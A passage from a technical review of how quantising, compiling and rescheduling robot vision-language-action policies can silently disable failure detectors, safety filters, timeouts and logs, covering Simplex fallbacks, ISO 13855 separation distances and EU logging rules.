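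Neither detector has a published test on a compiled or quantised policy. The nearest evidence is from *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), which tested a *SAFE*-style detector on a physical robot in scenes changed by clutter, new objects and different lighting. The study then added runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST and from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0. However, a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.77 and 0.73 respectively, so for π0 even the improved detector fell short of that baseline.

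Quantisation changes the hidden states, so an engineer would probably have to retrain the detector as well as reset its threshold. For Seligmann and colleagues' distance score, the engineer would also recalculate μ and Σ from the quantised model. At full precision, this calculation took the team about an hour per task.

### Detectors that see only actions

A detector that reads only actions is much harder to lose in compilation, because every engine has to return actions. Gupta compared such detectors on three policies in simulation. VQ-BeT, which chooses from a fixed set of movement codes, and Diffusion Policy, which refines continuous actions from noise, pushed a T-shaped block. ACT, which predicts continuous action chunks, controlled two arms with 14 joints. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure from three properties of the actions.

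| Property of the actions | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the direction reverses | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Frequent reversals were a sign of failure in all three policies, probably because a robot that keeps changing direction is making no progress. Jerk was informative for VQ-BeT, which jumps between codes, but not for Diffusion Policy, which fails with smooth movements that stall. Speed violations were close to useless for the two continuous policies. Gupta concludes that developers should choose detectors to suit the policy and stop relying on speed checks to predict failure. That conclusion is fair, but a speed limit also keeps the arm from hitting the technician hard, whether or not the task succeeds.

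These results come from 50 to 100 runs per policy. All three policies are small, and none is built on a vision-language model. Gupta did not test OpenVLA or π0. The scores describe whole runs, so they don't show how early a detector would have flagged a failure.

Seligmann and colleagues provide some evidence on larger models, using a comparison of overlapping chunks that also needs only actions. With π0.5, that comparison alone did better than the combined detector on three of the six physical tasks, including 0.99 against 0.74 in a kitchen task, and slightly worse on the other three. The hidden-state score was more useful when the robot kept repeating the same failed movement, because its plans then agreed with each other. A robot that lost access to its hidden states in compilation could therefore still have a useful detector, as long as its chunks overlapped. If re-scheduling made the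 robot play every chunk to the end, there would be no overlap to compare and this detector would be lost too.

Acceleration can also change a policy's actions enough to cause false alarms. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 with two methods that skip part of the denoising computation. In a task with two bottles, the average jerk in the policy's output was 1.45 and 2.16 times that of the original. A jerk alarm with a threshold set on the original policy would probably fire too often on the faster versions. In simulation, later smoothing hid the difference, and the executed movements had slightly less jerk than the original policy's. On a physical robot, the executed movements had 1.35 and 1.43 times the original's jerk. An engineer who tuned the detector on executed movements in simulation would therefore see no problem until the policy ran on the real arm.

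Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour in *No Free Checker* and find that the fewer resources a verdict takes and the earlier it comes, the less information it gives about the task. Signals taken from the policy itself are the easiest to get, but they describe the model and are only indirect evidence of whether the robot will complete a task such as moving a bowl to a tray.

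### How compilation cuts off a hidden-state detector

Suppose a team has a working detector on the original PyTorch policy and then optimises the policy for the robot. The detector can lose its input in a few ordinary steps:

1. In the original program, a hook copies the hidden state whenever the last layer runs, and the detector reads the copy.
2. The team exports the policy and builds a TensorRT engine that returns only the actions. The hook is Python code outside the exported network, so the engine doesn't contain it.
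3. The builder merges the last layer with its neighbours, which may remove the hidden state altogether.
4. The detector keeps reading the last copy it received. If that copy came from a normal moment, the detector never raises an alarm again.

Attaching a number to each copy, and increasing it with every policy call, would expose the fault because the detector could use the number to check whether its input had stopped changing.

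Compiling within PyTorch is less drastic. Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, a documentation page last updated in January 2026, explains that torch.compile once ignored hooks. It now runs them if the developer attaches them before compiling and leaves them unchanged. By default, the compiled program does not detect hooks that are added, changed or removed later, so the detector can fail if the startup script attaches its hook after compiling. Turning off the skip_nnmodule_hook_guards setting makes the program check for changed hooks and recompile, but slows it somewhat.

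Hooks can also slow the policy down, because on some common layers a hook forces a graph break, so the layer runs outside the compiled program. In *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a developer kept hooks running by excluding their code from compilation. Someone replied that this was reasonable but recommended turning the code into a custom operator, which avoids the break and may also allow export.

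In TensorRT, the engineer has to choose the hidden state as an output before building the engine. NVIDIA's *TensorRT 11.0.0* reference lists two commands for exposing an internal value, markOutput and markDebug. NVIDIA's *Engine Tools and Debugging* compares them:

| Way to expose a value | Effect on the engine |
|---|---|
| Extra output | The program must reserve memory for the value in advance |
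| Chosen debug value | Can prevent merging and so slow the engine, but the program can switch it off while running |
| All values that survive merging | Leaves merging and speed intact, but values removed by merging stay unavailable |

NVIDIA gives no figures for the slowdown. Copying the data should take little time, since a hidden state of 2,048 numbers in 16-bit format takes up only 4 KB. The output would slow the engine more if it prevented any merging, and the only way to find out is to build the engine with and without the output and time both.

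For a detector that runs all the time, an ordinary extra output seems better than a debug value. The engine passes debug values to the program by calling a function during inference, which may not work with a CUDA graph because NVIDIA supports recording only for models that need no CPU involvement midway. A recorded graph writes its outputs to the same memory on every run, so the detector must copy the hidden state before the next run overwrites it. Otherwise, it could judge one chunk using the hidden state of another.

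TensorRT joins the names of merged layers with a plus sign in the build log, so a layer called "ip1 + relu1" no longer produces a separate value between ip1 and relu1.

### What a log must contain

For every control period, the log has to record the proposed action, the executed action and each safeguard's result. If the gripper touches the technician's hand, an investigator needs these records to work out why. The policy may have proposed a dangerous movement that the filter allowed, the filter may have corrected the movement too late, or the robot may have executed an old action that the filter never checked.

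The log also needs timestamps from synchronised clocks. Suppose the camera captured a hand at 0 ms, the filter approved a movement at 20 ms and the motor started at 30 ms. If the camera's clock is 25 ms ahead, the log shows the hand appearing at 25 ms, after the approval. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the filter could not have received data about the hand before approving the movement. Each component should record the time when an event happens, because a busy program may write the entry much later.

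The log should identify the versions of the policy, the compiled engine and every threshold. Xu and colleagues found that two engines built from the same weights can give different gripper commands on the same image, so the model's name alone is not enough to repeat a decision. For policies that start from random noise, the log should also include the noise or its seed. Even a seed may not be enough, because Chen and colleagues found in simulation that a restored scene could be judged against another scene's targets. On a robot, the equivalent would be saving the images and joint positions but not the distance limit that the filter was using.

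| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time of each image, inference result, verdict and motor command | Was the information fresh, and did the safeguard respond in time? |
| Images, robot state, instruction and starting noise | What did the policy receive? |
| Proposed and executed actions | Did anything change the action on its way to the motors? |
| Verdicts, scores and flags, including "did not run" | Which safeguards were active, and what did they decide? |
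| Versions of the model, engine, thresholds and settings | Can someone repeat the decision? |

### The cost of recording

Video is the slowest part of logging. Chen and colleagues measured how much time it adds in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, on a task in which the robot puts down a fan. Recording lengthened the average episode from 86.42 to 160.41 seconds (about 85%) on an A800 data-centre GPU, and from 24.22 to 39.97 seconds (65%) on an RTX 4090. The simulator rendered the policy's own camera images whether or not recording was on, so the difference comes from the additional video. These slowdowns explain why developers who want fast tests switch recording off. A physical robot doesn't have to render anything, so its overhead could be much smaller.

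Chen and colleagues recorded the paths of the gripper and the objects, and watched videos only where these paths looked suspicious. This works well in a simulator, where the exact position of every object is available. A physical robot has only estimates, and a log of estimated positions can't show a hand that the detector missed, so the log also needs at least some images.

Three uncompressed colour images of 224 × 224 pixels take about 450 KB, so saving them at 20 Hz takes about 9 MB per second, or 32 GB per hour. If the policy runs four times a second and the robot saves only the images that the policy used, the total falls to 6.5 GB per hour. The numerical entries take only 144 MB per hour at 2 KB per control period, so there is little reason to save only some of them.

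Another option is to keep the last 30 seconds of images in memory, about 270 MB, and save them when something goes wrong. However, optimisation may have disabled the flag that triggers saving, and the robot would then save nothing from the incidents that matter most. An emergency stop or an unexpected force on the arm should therefore also trigger saving. Saving a few random periods of ordinary operation would let engineers compare them with the incidents.

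Writing to disk can take unpredictably long, so the control program should place each entry in a queue in memory and let a separate process write it. If the disk can't keep up and the queue fills, the program should discard images before verdicts. It should also record how many entries it lost, since an unexplained gap looks the same as a period when nothing happened. A power cut destroys whatever is still in the queue, so the program should write urgent entries, such as a raised flag, immediately. Background writing still uses processor time and memory that the policy and the filter need, so speed tests should run with the log switched on.

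### Legal duties to keep logs

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is one of two EU laws that require some robots to keep records. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers industrial robot arms. Its Annex III requires control systems to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine has gone on sale or into use. The log must cover five years after each upload. Replacing a learned safety filter with a quantised version on a robot already in use would probably count as such an upload, even if the developers regard the two as the same filter.

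The regulation has a stricter rule for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. This rule would cover a safety filter's decisions, but not necessarily every action the policy proposes. It is unclear whether a policy counts as self-evolving if its weights no longer change after training. Both rules exist so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, so a log that satisfies them may still lack the detail needed to reconstruct an accident.

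The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply to a robot's AI only if the Act classes it as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and monitor the system in use, but for robots the article doesn't specify contents such as images or engine versions. Other articles require providers and the organisations using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

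As first adopted, the Act treated AI as high-risk if it was a safety component of a machine that needed an outside conformity assessment. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review. The later date is meant for AI built into regulated products. Whether Article 12 applies directly to a robot depends on how the Act now treats machinery, so manufacturers need to check the amended text.

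## Scheduling and fallback controllers

A failure flag protects the technician only if another controller takes over in time to stop the arm. Optimisation affects how much time that controller has, because it changes when the policy runs, how old the policy's information is and which other programs compete for the processor.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often build this handover as a Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The high-performance controller, which on the workbench is the VLA policy, performs the task but has no safety guarantee. The trusted controller is simpler and often slower, but engineers can show that it keeps the robot safe if it takes over within a known region of states. In every control period, a decision module chooses which controller commands the motors.

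*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for switching between two controllers on a delivery robot. A decision module predicts the state the robot would reach after one control period if it executed the high-performance controller's proposed action. The high-performance controller keeps control only if the trusted controller could still recover safely from that state.

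The switching module must hand control to the stop routine before the robot reaches the limit. Suppose the gripper moves at 0.25 m/s towards a fixed post and the stop routine brakes at 1 m/s². The gripper needs 0.25² / (2 × 1) m, or about 31 mm, to stop, and it travels 12.5 mm in each 50 ms control period. If it is 45 mm from the post, the policy can keep control for one more period, because 32.5 mm will remain. If it is 40 mm away, only 27.5 mm would remain after another period, so the module must switch immediately.

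After taking over from the policy, the trusted controller keeps control for a minimum period, called the dwell time, even if the policy's next action looks safe. Without this minimum, the robot could switch rapidly between the two controllers and become unstable, even if each is stable on its own.

The decision itself can be fast. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did most of the calculation of the recoverable region in advance. Their decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than 10% of the control period. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, so an average is a poor basis for a safety deadline. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, but it was a wheeled robot following a path. The recoverable region for an arm next to a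 person would change whenever the person moved.

The whole handover has to satisfy a timing condition:

t_sensing + t_detection + t_switching + t_stopping ≤ t_hazard

Suppose the technician's hand will enter the arm's path in 400 ms. The camera needs 50 ms to deliver an image, the detector 60 ms to find the hand, the decision module 20 ms to switch and the arm 250 ms to brake. The total is 380 ms, which leaves 20 ms to spare. If an optimised policy runs continuously on the same processor and delays the detector by 50 ms, the total rises to 430 ms and the arm is still moving when the hand arrives. Speeding up the policy shortens none of the four delays unless detection depends on the policy's output, as it does with a confidence estimate.

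### How much distance a delay costs

Safety standards express the same condition as a distance. ISO 13855 covers the placement of protective devices such as light curtains, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives its formula as

S = K × T + C

Here S is the minimum distance between the detection device and the hazard, K is the person's approach speed, and T is the total time until the machine has stopped. C allows for how far someone can reach past the device before it detects them. The standard sets K at 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm.

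*Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes an arm that took 100 ms to react and 430 ms to stop. A person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 848 mm in that time. If re-scheduling adds 100 ms to the reaction time, the distance grows by 160 mm to 1,008 mm. At the speed used for a reaching hand, the same delay adds 200 mm, equal to the 20 cm limit in the workbench filter. An arm moving towards the person at 500 mm/s, the robot speed assumed in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), covers another 50 mm during the added 100 ms.

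ISO revised ISO 13855 in 2024, so designers should take the formula and its constants from that edition. For robots that share a workspace with people, the corresponding formulas are in ISO 10218:2025. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), these formulas moved from a technical specification to a normative annex, which makes them part of the standard's requirements.

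The separation distance between the robot and people has to be calculated from the robot's longest reaction time. If optimisation cuts the average from 100 to 60 ms but the worst case stays at 100 ms, the required distance does not change. If the worst case gets longer, people have to stay further away, even if the average improves.

### Asynchronous execution and real-time chunking

Asynchronous execution can still leave a pause between chunks. *SR-VLA* (2026) gives the length of this pause as max(0, T_inf − T_hidden), where T_inf is the time needed to prepare the next chunk and T_hidden is the part of that time that overlaps with movement. If preparation takes 150 ms and the arm has 100 ms of movement left, it stands still for 50 ms.

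The overlap removes the pause but not the delay. If inference takes time δ and the control period is Δt, a new chunk is ready d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋ periods (rounded down) after the robot captures the image it is computed from. Unoptimised π0.5 takes 318 ms on the Jetson Thor, so d is 6 at a control period of 50 ms. If the robot executes ten actions before switching chunks, the first is based on an observation six periods old and the last on one 15 periods old, or 750 ms. With the optimised time of 44 ms, d is 0 and the last action is based on an observation nine periods old, or 450 ms.

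Running the policy on a remote computer can add more delay than optimisation removes. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, lists estimated delays for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, at a 20 ms control period. The delay is two control periods (d = 2) with a Jetson Thor on the robot, and 13 (d = 13) with a much faster data-centre GPU reached over 4G and a slow cloud link.

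Old observations are only part of the problem, because consecutive chunks may also disagree. The current chunk may take the gripper over an obstacle while the next one, based on a newer image, goes under it. Switching between them halfway makes the arm jerk. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced real-time chunking to prevent this. The method works as follows:

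1. The robot estimates the next delay from recent ones and starts inference early enough that the queue never runs out.
2. It freezes the first d actions of the new chunk at the values in the current chunk, because the arm will have executed them by the time the new chunk is ready.
3. It generates the remaining actions so that they continue smoothly from the frozen ones, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture.

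In one example with 16 actions per chunk and d = 4, the method freezes the first four actions. It can change the next seven but pulls them towards the old plan, more weakly for later actions. The last five are new.

With real-time chunking, a physical robot performed the same movement 20% faster than when it stopped for each inference call, and it completed precise tasks such as lighting a match with delays above 300 ms. But in Agouzoul's simulation with SmolVLA, the method's success rate fell from about 75% with no delay to about 20% at a delay of 20 steps. Switching chunks without smoothing had a success rate of about 61% with no delay and 10–12% at 20 steps, while a small extra network that corrected every action using the latest image still reached about 58%. In *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), a two-armed robot picked moving objects off a conveyor. Real-time chunking scored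 30 out of 100 and a policy trained to continue from frozen actions scored 96, though each method had only five trials.

Real-time chunking is meant to keep movement smooth, but it can slow the robot's reactions. The frozen actions don't take the new image into account. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the rest of the chunk should change course, but the method pulls it towards the old path. *World Action Models in Real Time* describes this as an open problem. A downstream safety filter must therefore still be able to override any queued action.

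The delay estimate is another weak point, because if the true delay is longer than the estimate, the robot switches to the wrong place in the new chunk and its position jumps. An overestimate does little harm. The conveyor robot used the median delay, eight periods of 100 ms, as its estimate, so as many as half of its calls could have taken longer. An engineer who optimises the policy should base the new estimate on the slow calls and measure those calls with the safeguards running.

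### How a full queue hides a stalled policy

Suppose the original program plays five actions, waits for the next chunk and starts the fallback controller if nothing arrives within 500 ms. If the policy freezes, the arm stands still while the timeout runs. An engineer then switches to asynchronous execution with a queue of up to 50 actions. The motor program takes one action from the queue every 50 ms, and the timeout now checks whether the motor program received an action.

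If the policy freezes just after filling the queue, the motor program keeps receiving valid actions for 2.5 seconds, and the 500 ms timeout begins only after that. At 0.25 m/s, the arm can move more than 60 cm in those 2.5 seconds without using a new image. The timeout code is unchanged and would pass a test that disconnected the queue, but it no longer detects a stalled policy promptly. This effect follows from the design, because the queue is meant to supply an action in every control period, but nobody seems to have measured it on a robot.

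The timeout should instead limit the age of the image used to compute each action. In the optimised example above, normal actions are based on images up to 450 ms old. With a limit of 600 ms, the fallback controller would take over at most 600 ms after the last image that the policy used, however many actions remained in the queue.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and systems, recommends timestamps, a maximum length for the action queue, a way to cancel actions and rules for results that arrive too late. It warns that longer queues tolerate more delay but also prolong outdated behaviour. When the fallback controller takes over, the program must also empty the queue, or the arm could resume an old movement when the policy regains control.

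The survey also describes how SmolVLA's queue skips an observation that is nearly identical to the previous one, unless the queue is empty. This saves computation when the scene is still, but a frozen camera also produces identical images. The robot would then keep executing queued actions without querying the policy, so a check for a frozen camera has to run before the queue compares observations.

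A queue can also make a safety check out of date. Suppose the filter checks ten actions together when a chunk arrives. The tenth would bring the gripper to a point 400 mm from the technician's hand, which meets the 200 mm minimum. By the time the arm executes it 450 ms later, a hand moving towards that point at 0.5 m/s has come 225 mm closer and is 175 mm away. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, explicitly exclude from their safety guarantee a person who moves into the robot's path after the check. The remedy is to check each action again just before execution, using the hand's current position. A geometric filter can do this quickly, since the barrier program of Hu and colleagues took less than half a millisecond.

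### A monitor that cancels old actions

*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that cancels queued actions when the scene stops developing as expected. A small network predicts how the visual features should change after each action, and the monitor compares this prediction with the actual change. If the mismatch stays above a threshold for five consecutive steps, the robot discards the remaining queued actions and plans again, with an adjustment that steers the new plan back on course.

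In simulation, with π0.5 on the MetaWorld benchmark, cancelling old actions alone raised success from 48.7% to 60.4%, and the adjusted plan raised it further to 64.4%. On a physical arm, success in tasks where a person moved the object or target rose from 40% to 68%.

The monitor takes 26.96 ms per step on average, but it runs while the arm moves, so it adds only 0.008 ms of waiting to the control loop. None of 500 timed steps missed the arm's 100 ms control period. This is good evidence that the monitor hardly slows the robot, but weaker evidence that it will always finish on time, because the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or more than 200 misses an hour. The researchers measured these times on a data-centre GPU, and even on that hardware a robot with a 20 ms control period would need a faster monitor.

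A system with low waiting time can still react slowly. Pan and colleagues calculate that the monitor takes about 400 ms to stop the old actions, because it waits for five consecutive mismatches. At the walking speed in ISO 13855, a person covers 640 mm in that time. Computing the new plan takes another 243 ms. The monitor is useful for rescuing a failing grasp, but a separate component has to protect the technician.

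### When the policy and safeguards share a processor

A safeguard can miss its deadline even if it runs on a different part of the chip from the policy, because the CPU and GPU share memory on many robot computers. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that robot tasks on the CPU of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while a language model ran on the GPU. They found no slowdown in the same test on a server with separate GPU memory.

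The GPU issues thousands of memory requests at once, which crowd out the few from the CPU. Restricting the language model to 8 of the GPU's 48 processing units helped little. Pausing the models whenever a CPU task started didn't work well either, because each model finished its current pass before pausing. One pass took about 70 ms for the language model and 285 ms for an image in the vision-language model, while the CPU tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 ms. In one test, the worst-affected task missed 84.8% of its deadlines with this method.

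*Ripple* divides each pass into groups of layers and can pause between them. It also learns how much each gigabyte of GPU memory traffic delays each CPU task. The traffic it can allow during a task is roughly

A = (D − a) / κ

where D is the task's deadline, a is its duration without interference and κ is the delay per gigabyte. Suppose a map of nearby obstacles takes 40 ms to update, has a deadline of 60 ms and loses 4 ms per gigabyte. The GPU may then move 5 GB during the update. A language model with 8 billion parameters moves about 15 GB to produce one token, so it would get through a third of the token before having to wait.

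Zhang and Ma allowed each CPU task to miss at most 2% of its deadlines. *Ripple* was the only method tested that met this limit in all four workload combinations and at every deadline setting, and the vision-language model also met its own deadlines. In two one-hour runs, missed deadlines stayed within the limit in every 100-second period. However, *Ripple* slowed the language model's text generation, especially when the CPU deadlines were tight.

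A 2% limit on missed deadlines is too loose for a safety function, because a task that runs ten times a second could miss 720 deadlines an hour and still pass. The experiment used language and vision-language models, but no policy that produces robot actions. A scheduler like *Ripple* also needs to pause inference partway. GR00T's optimised action generator runs as one recorded CUDA graph, so an engineer would have to divide that recording before the scheduler could interrupt it.

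Quantisation might reduce this kind of contention, because 4-bit weights need about a quarter of the memory traffic of 16-bit weights. The benefit disappears if developers use the time saved to run the policy four times as often. Tests of whether the safeguard meets its deadlines therefore have to run the policy at the rate planned for the robot.

Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) apply the Simplex idea to scheduling in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*. They prepare a schedule in advance that meets every essential deadline even if each computation takes its worst-case time. While the system runs, a learned scheduler proposes ways to fit in more optional work. A fixed check accepts a proposal only if all essential work can still finish on time. Otherwise, the system returns to the prepared schedule and drops the proposed optional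 work. On a robot, the safety filter would count as essential and extra policy calls as optional.

This gives a much stronger guarantee than a limit on missed deadlines, but it depends on reliable worst-case times, which are hard to establish when memory contention can double a task's duration. Moving the safeguard to separate hardware would avoid some of this difficulty.

### Stop, hold, retreat or correct

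Once a safeguard rejects an action, the robot needs a fallback. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (September 2026), Cao, Song and colleagues found in simulation that the choice of fallback can matter more than the exact rule for rejecting actions. OpenVLA carried objects past a battery with two exposed terminals. A conductive object close to both terminals at once can short-circuit the battery, so the researchers counted a hazard whenever such an object was within 20 mm of both.

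They kept the policy and the filter's rule the same and compared four responses to a rejected action. Holding cancels the arm's commanded movement for that step. Retreating moves the object in the direction that gains the most clearance. Minimal correction makes roughly the smallest change that satisfies a barrier condition like those used in other safety filters. A sampled search tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the original action. The table gives results for the rule that rejects an action if it would bring the object within 20 mm of both terminals, with about 192 episodes per response.

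| Response | Task success | Episodes with a hazard | Steps with a rejected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Minimal correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding was much safer than having no filter, but it was not measurably safer than retreating and cut task success by 28 percentage points. The results for two other rules were similar. A likely reason is that holding leaves the scene almost unchanged, so the policy outputs much the same action and the filter rejects it again. This would explain why the filter intervened about ten times as often with holding as with retreating.

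The two responses that stayed close to the policy's action preserved success but left far more hazards. They tend to keep the object near the limit, where a small error can push it across. The filter's margin in this test also equalled the 20 mm distance that counted as a hazard, which left no allowance for error. A wider margin might have made minimal correction safer, but Cao and colleagues compared the responses at only one margin per rule.

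Retreating also worked best with a second policy that carried a bowl, lowering the hazard rate from 9.4% to between 3.1% and 6.2%, depending on the rule. Under the one rule tested with all four responses, holding and the two responses closest to the policy's action left the rate at 9.4%. When the battery's position varied between episodes, holding achieved 54.2% task success with hazards in 2.1% of episodes, while retreating achieved 70.3% with hazards in 0.5%.

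These experiments used exact distances from the simulator and a stationary hazard. Cao and colleagues also tested the retreating filter with wrong distances. Independent errors in the terminals' positions, with a standard deviation of 20 mm, raised the hazard rate under one rule from 1.6% to 9.4%. An error half as large in the object's estimated size raised it to 12.0%, because it shifted both distances in the same direction. A quantised detector that consistently overestimated distances would probably have a similar effect, even if its average error looked small.

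The study did not test a full stop, in which the arm brakes and waits for a person or another controller to restart it. A stop interrupts the task but does not require information about where the arm can move safely. Retreating is reasonable when the robot can locate the hazard and has free space behind it. Stopping is better if the hand detector has failed or its output is too old, because the arm could retreat into the technician.

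### A ladder of fallbacks

A robot can also combine several responses. Zhong and colleagues, in a paper from August 2026, use a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), a model that predicts how a scene will develop in a compressed form without generating images. It ranks up to 16 possible action chunks by expected progress and risk. A separate shield, with fixed rules and no learned parts, then removes every chunk that would break a constraint such as a joint limit or a minimum clearance. If no chunk is left, the robot works through four steps in order:

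1. Stop, using a braking movement that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Recover, by reversing along the recent path to the last state in which an acceptable action existed.
3. Replan, with more candidate chunks, a shorter planning horizon and more varied proposals.
4. Escalate, by asking a person to take remote control and saving the observations for later study.

The shield also checks that the robot will still be able to brake safely after the actions it is about to execute. This is the Simplex condition again. Without it, the first step of the ladder, stopping, might not be available when the robot needs it. Because a stop should always be possible, the later steps are best seen as ways to get the robot moving again.

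The design keeps slow computation out of the safety check. On a Jetson AGX Orin, choosing a chunk takes 590 ms at the median and 870 ms at P99, while the shield takes 14 ms. The control loop never waits for the ranking. If the ranking is too old or the connection to a remote computer fails, the robot uses the policy's own proposals, and the same shield still checks them. An engineer could therefore quantise the ranking model with less risk, because ranking errors can make the robot choose a worse action but can't make the shield accept a forbidden one.

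Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated episodes for each version of the system. The shield alone cut collisions from 18% to 4% of episodes, but the robot got stuck in 17% and used a fallback in 11%. Adding the ranking raised success from 55% to 62% and reduced stuck episodes to 9%, fallback use to 8% and collisions to 3%. The two versions have almost the same collision rate, so comparing only collisions would miss the ranking's main benefit.

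Engineers report how often the robot uses a fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stops constantly has few collisions but does little work. Fallback frequency also helps engineers compare an optimised policy with the reference model. If fallback use rises from 8% to 15% of episodes, the new policy may be proposing more dangerous actions, or a threshold may no longer suit it.

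A fall from 8% to 2% is harder to interpret. The faster policy may be getting into trouble less often, or the trigger may have lost its input during compilation, and task success could be the same either way. Counting each step of the ladder separately helps, because losing only the stops would point to a different fault than losing all four responses. The engineer can settle the question by deliberately causing a fault that should trigger the fallback and checking whether the arm stops.

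## Whether safeguards should run separately from the model

Optimisation often damages a safeguard because the safeguard shares a program, weights or a processor with the policy. Running it separately removes much of that risk. But a separate safeguard can't use the information the model has extracted about the scene, and some hazards are hard to recognise without it.

### The argument for separation

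The argument has three steps:

1. Optimising a policy can alter anything that shares its graph (the operations the compiler translates), its weights or its processor.
2. A separate safeguard shares none of these.
3. Optimising the policy therefore leaves a separate safeguard intact.

The evidence so far supports the claim that optimising inference can damage safeguards. Compilation can cut off a detector's access to the model's hidden states, quantisation can make a threshold unsuitable, and a busy GPU can slow a safeguard running on the CPU. Optimisation doesn't always cause such damage, but engineers have to retest after every change to find out whether it has.

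Fully separating a safeguard from the policy is hard. A filter in its own program has its own graph and weights but may still compete with the policy for memory. Even a filter on its own processor may depend on parts that the policy also uses. The table lists some likely connections, inferred from how such systems work.

| Shared part | How optimising the policy could affect the safeguard | Remedy |
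|---|---|---|
| Camera | Engineers lower the image resolution to save time, and the hand detector misses a hand | A separate sensor |
| Power supply | The policy runs continuously and draws more power, and a voltage dip resets both processors | A separate supply, and brakes that engage without power |
| Clock | A busy main computer stamps images late, so old data looks fresh | A separate clock that measures when data arrives |
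| Message format | A new policy server sends distances in centimetres instead of metres, so 15 cm looks like 15 m | A version number and a test of the whole connection |

*Practicable implementation of the requirements concerning safety-related embedded software* (Bömer, Büllesbach and colleagues, 2021), a guide for machine builders, lists seven errors that safety messages must withstand: repetition, loss, insertion, wrong order, corruption, delay and masquerade (appearing to come from another sender). A change of units is not among them, because the message still arrives intact and on time. Bömer and colleagues expect integration tests, which run the connected programs together, to find such conflicts in how programs interpret data.

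A second safeguard adds much less protection if the same cause can disable both. Suppose each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If 10% of failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 days, or 100 times as often. According to *IFA Report 2/2017e*, from Germany's statutory accident insurance association (DGUV), the benefit of a second channel is almost gone at 10%. The report describes a checklist in the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related machine controls. The checklist requires 65 out of 100 points for measures against common causes. Physically separating the signal paths earns only 15 points, and using different technologies or designs earns 20.

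An unchanged safeguard can also protect people less if the policy changes. If a faster policy moves the gripper at 0.30 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s, the stopping distance at a deceleration of 1 m/s² grows from 31 to 45 mm. A stop routine designed for the old speed would brake too late. Running the safeguard separately protects its code, but an engineer still has to check its inputs and the assumptions behind its limits.

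### What the model's own signals add

A distance sensor detects that the gripper is approaching a bowl, but its readings don't show whether the bowl is the target or an obstacle. KNOWS gets this information from the policy's attention. Such signals also require little extra computation, because the policy has already done most of the computation they need.

The main objection is that a safeguard of this kind can fail together with the model. If the policy mistakes a laptop for a tray, its attention, hidden states and confidence may all be consistent with the mistake. Seligmann and colleagues' detector has a similar weakness.

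Every new version of the model also requires new tests of the safeguard. *SAFE*'s physical experiment used 60 runs for each of 13 tasks, so repeating it after a change in quantisation would take 780 runs. A detector calibrated only on successful runs would be easier to recalibrate, but the engineer would still need failed runs to measure how many failures it catches.

These objections are strong reasons not to rely on the model's signals alone, but weaker reasons to discard those signals, since a detector that misses some failures can still catch others that a distance sensor would never register.

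### The case for modular guardrails

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument for separation in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They distinguish three kinds of safety. Action safety means respecting physical limits, for example, by avoiding collisions and excessive force. Decision safety means choosing actions that make sense in context, for example, by not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety means behaving in ways that people can predict, understand and trust.

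Kim and colleagues argue that no single mechanism can cover all three. Robots in open settings meet more hazards than anyone can list in advance, people's expectations change, and serious accidents are too rare to appear often in training data. The paper therefore rejects four simpler approaches:

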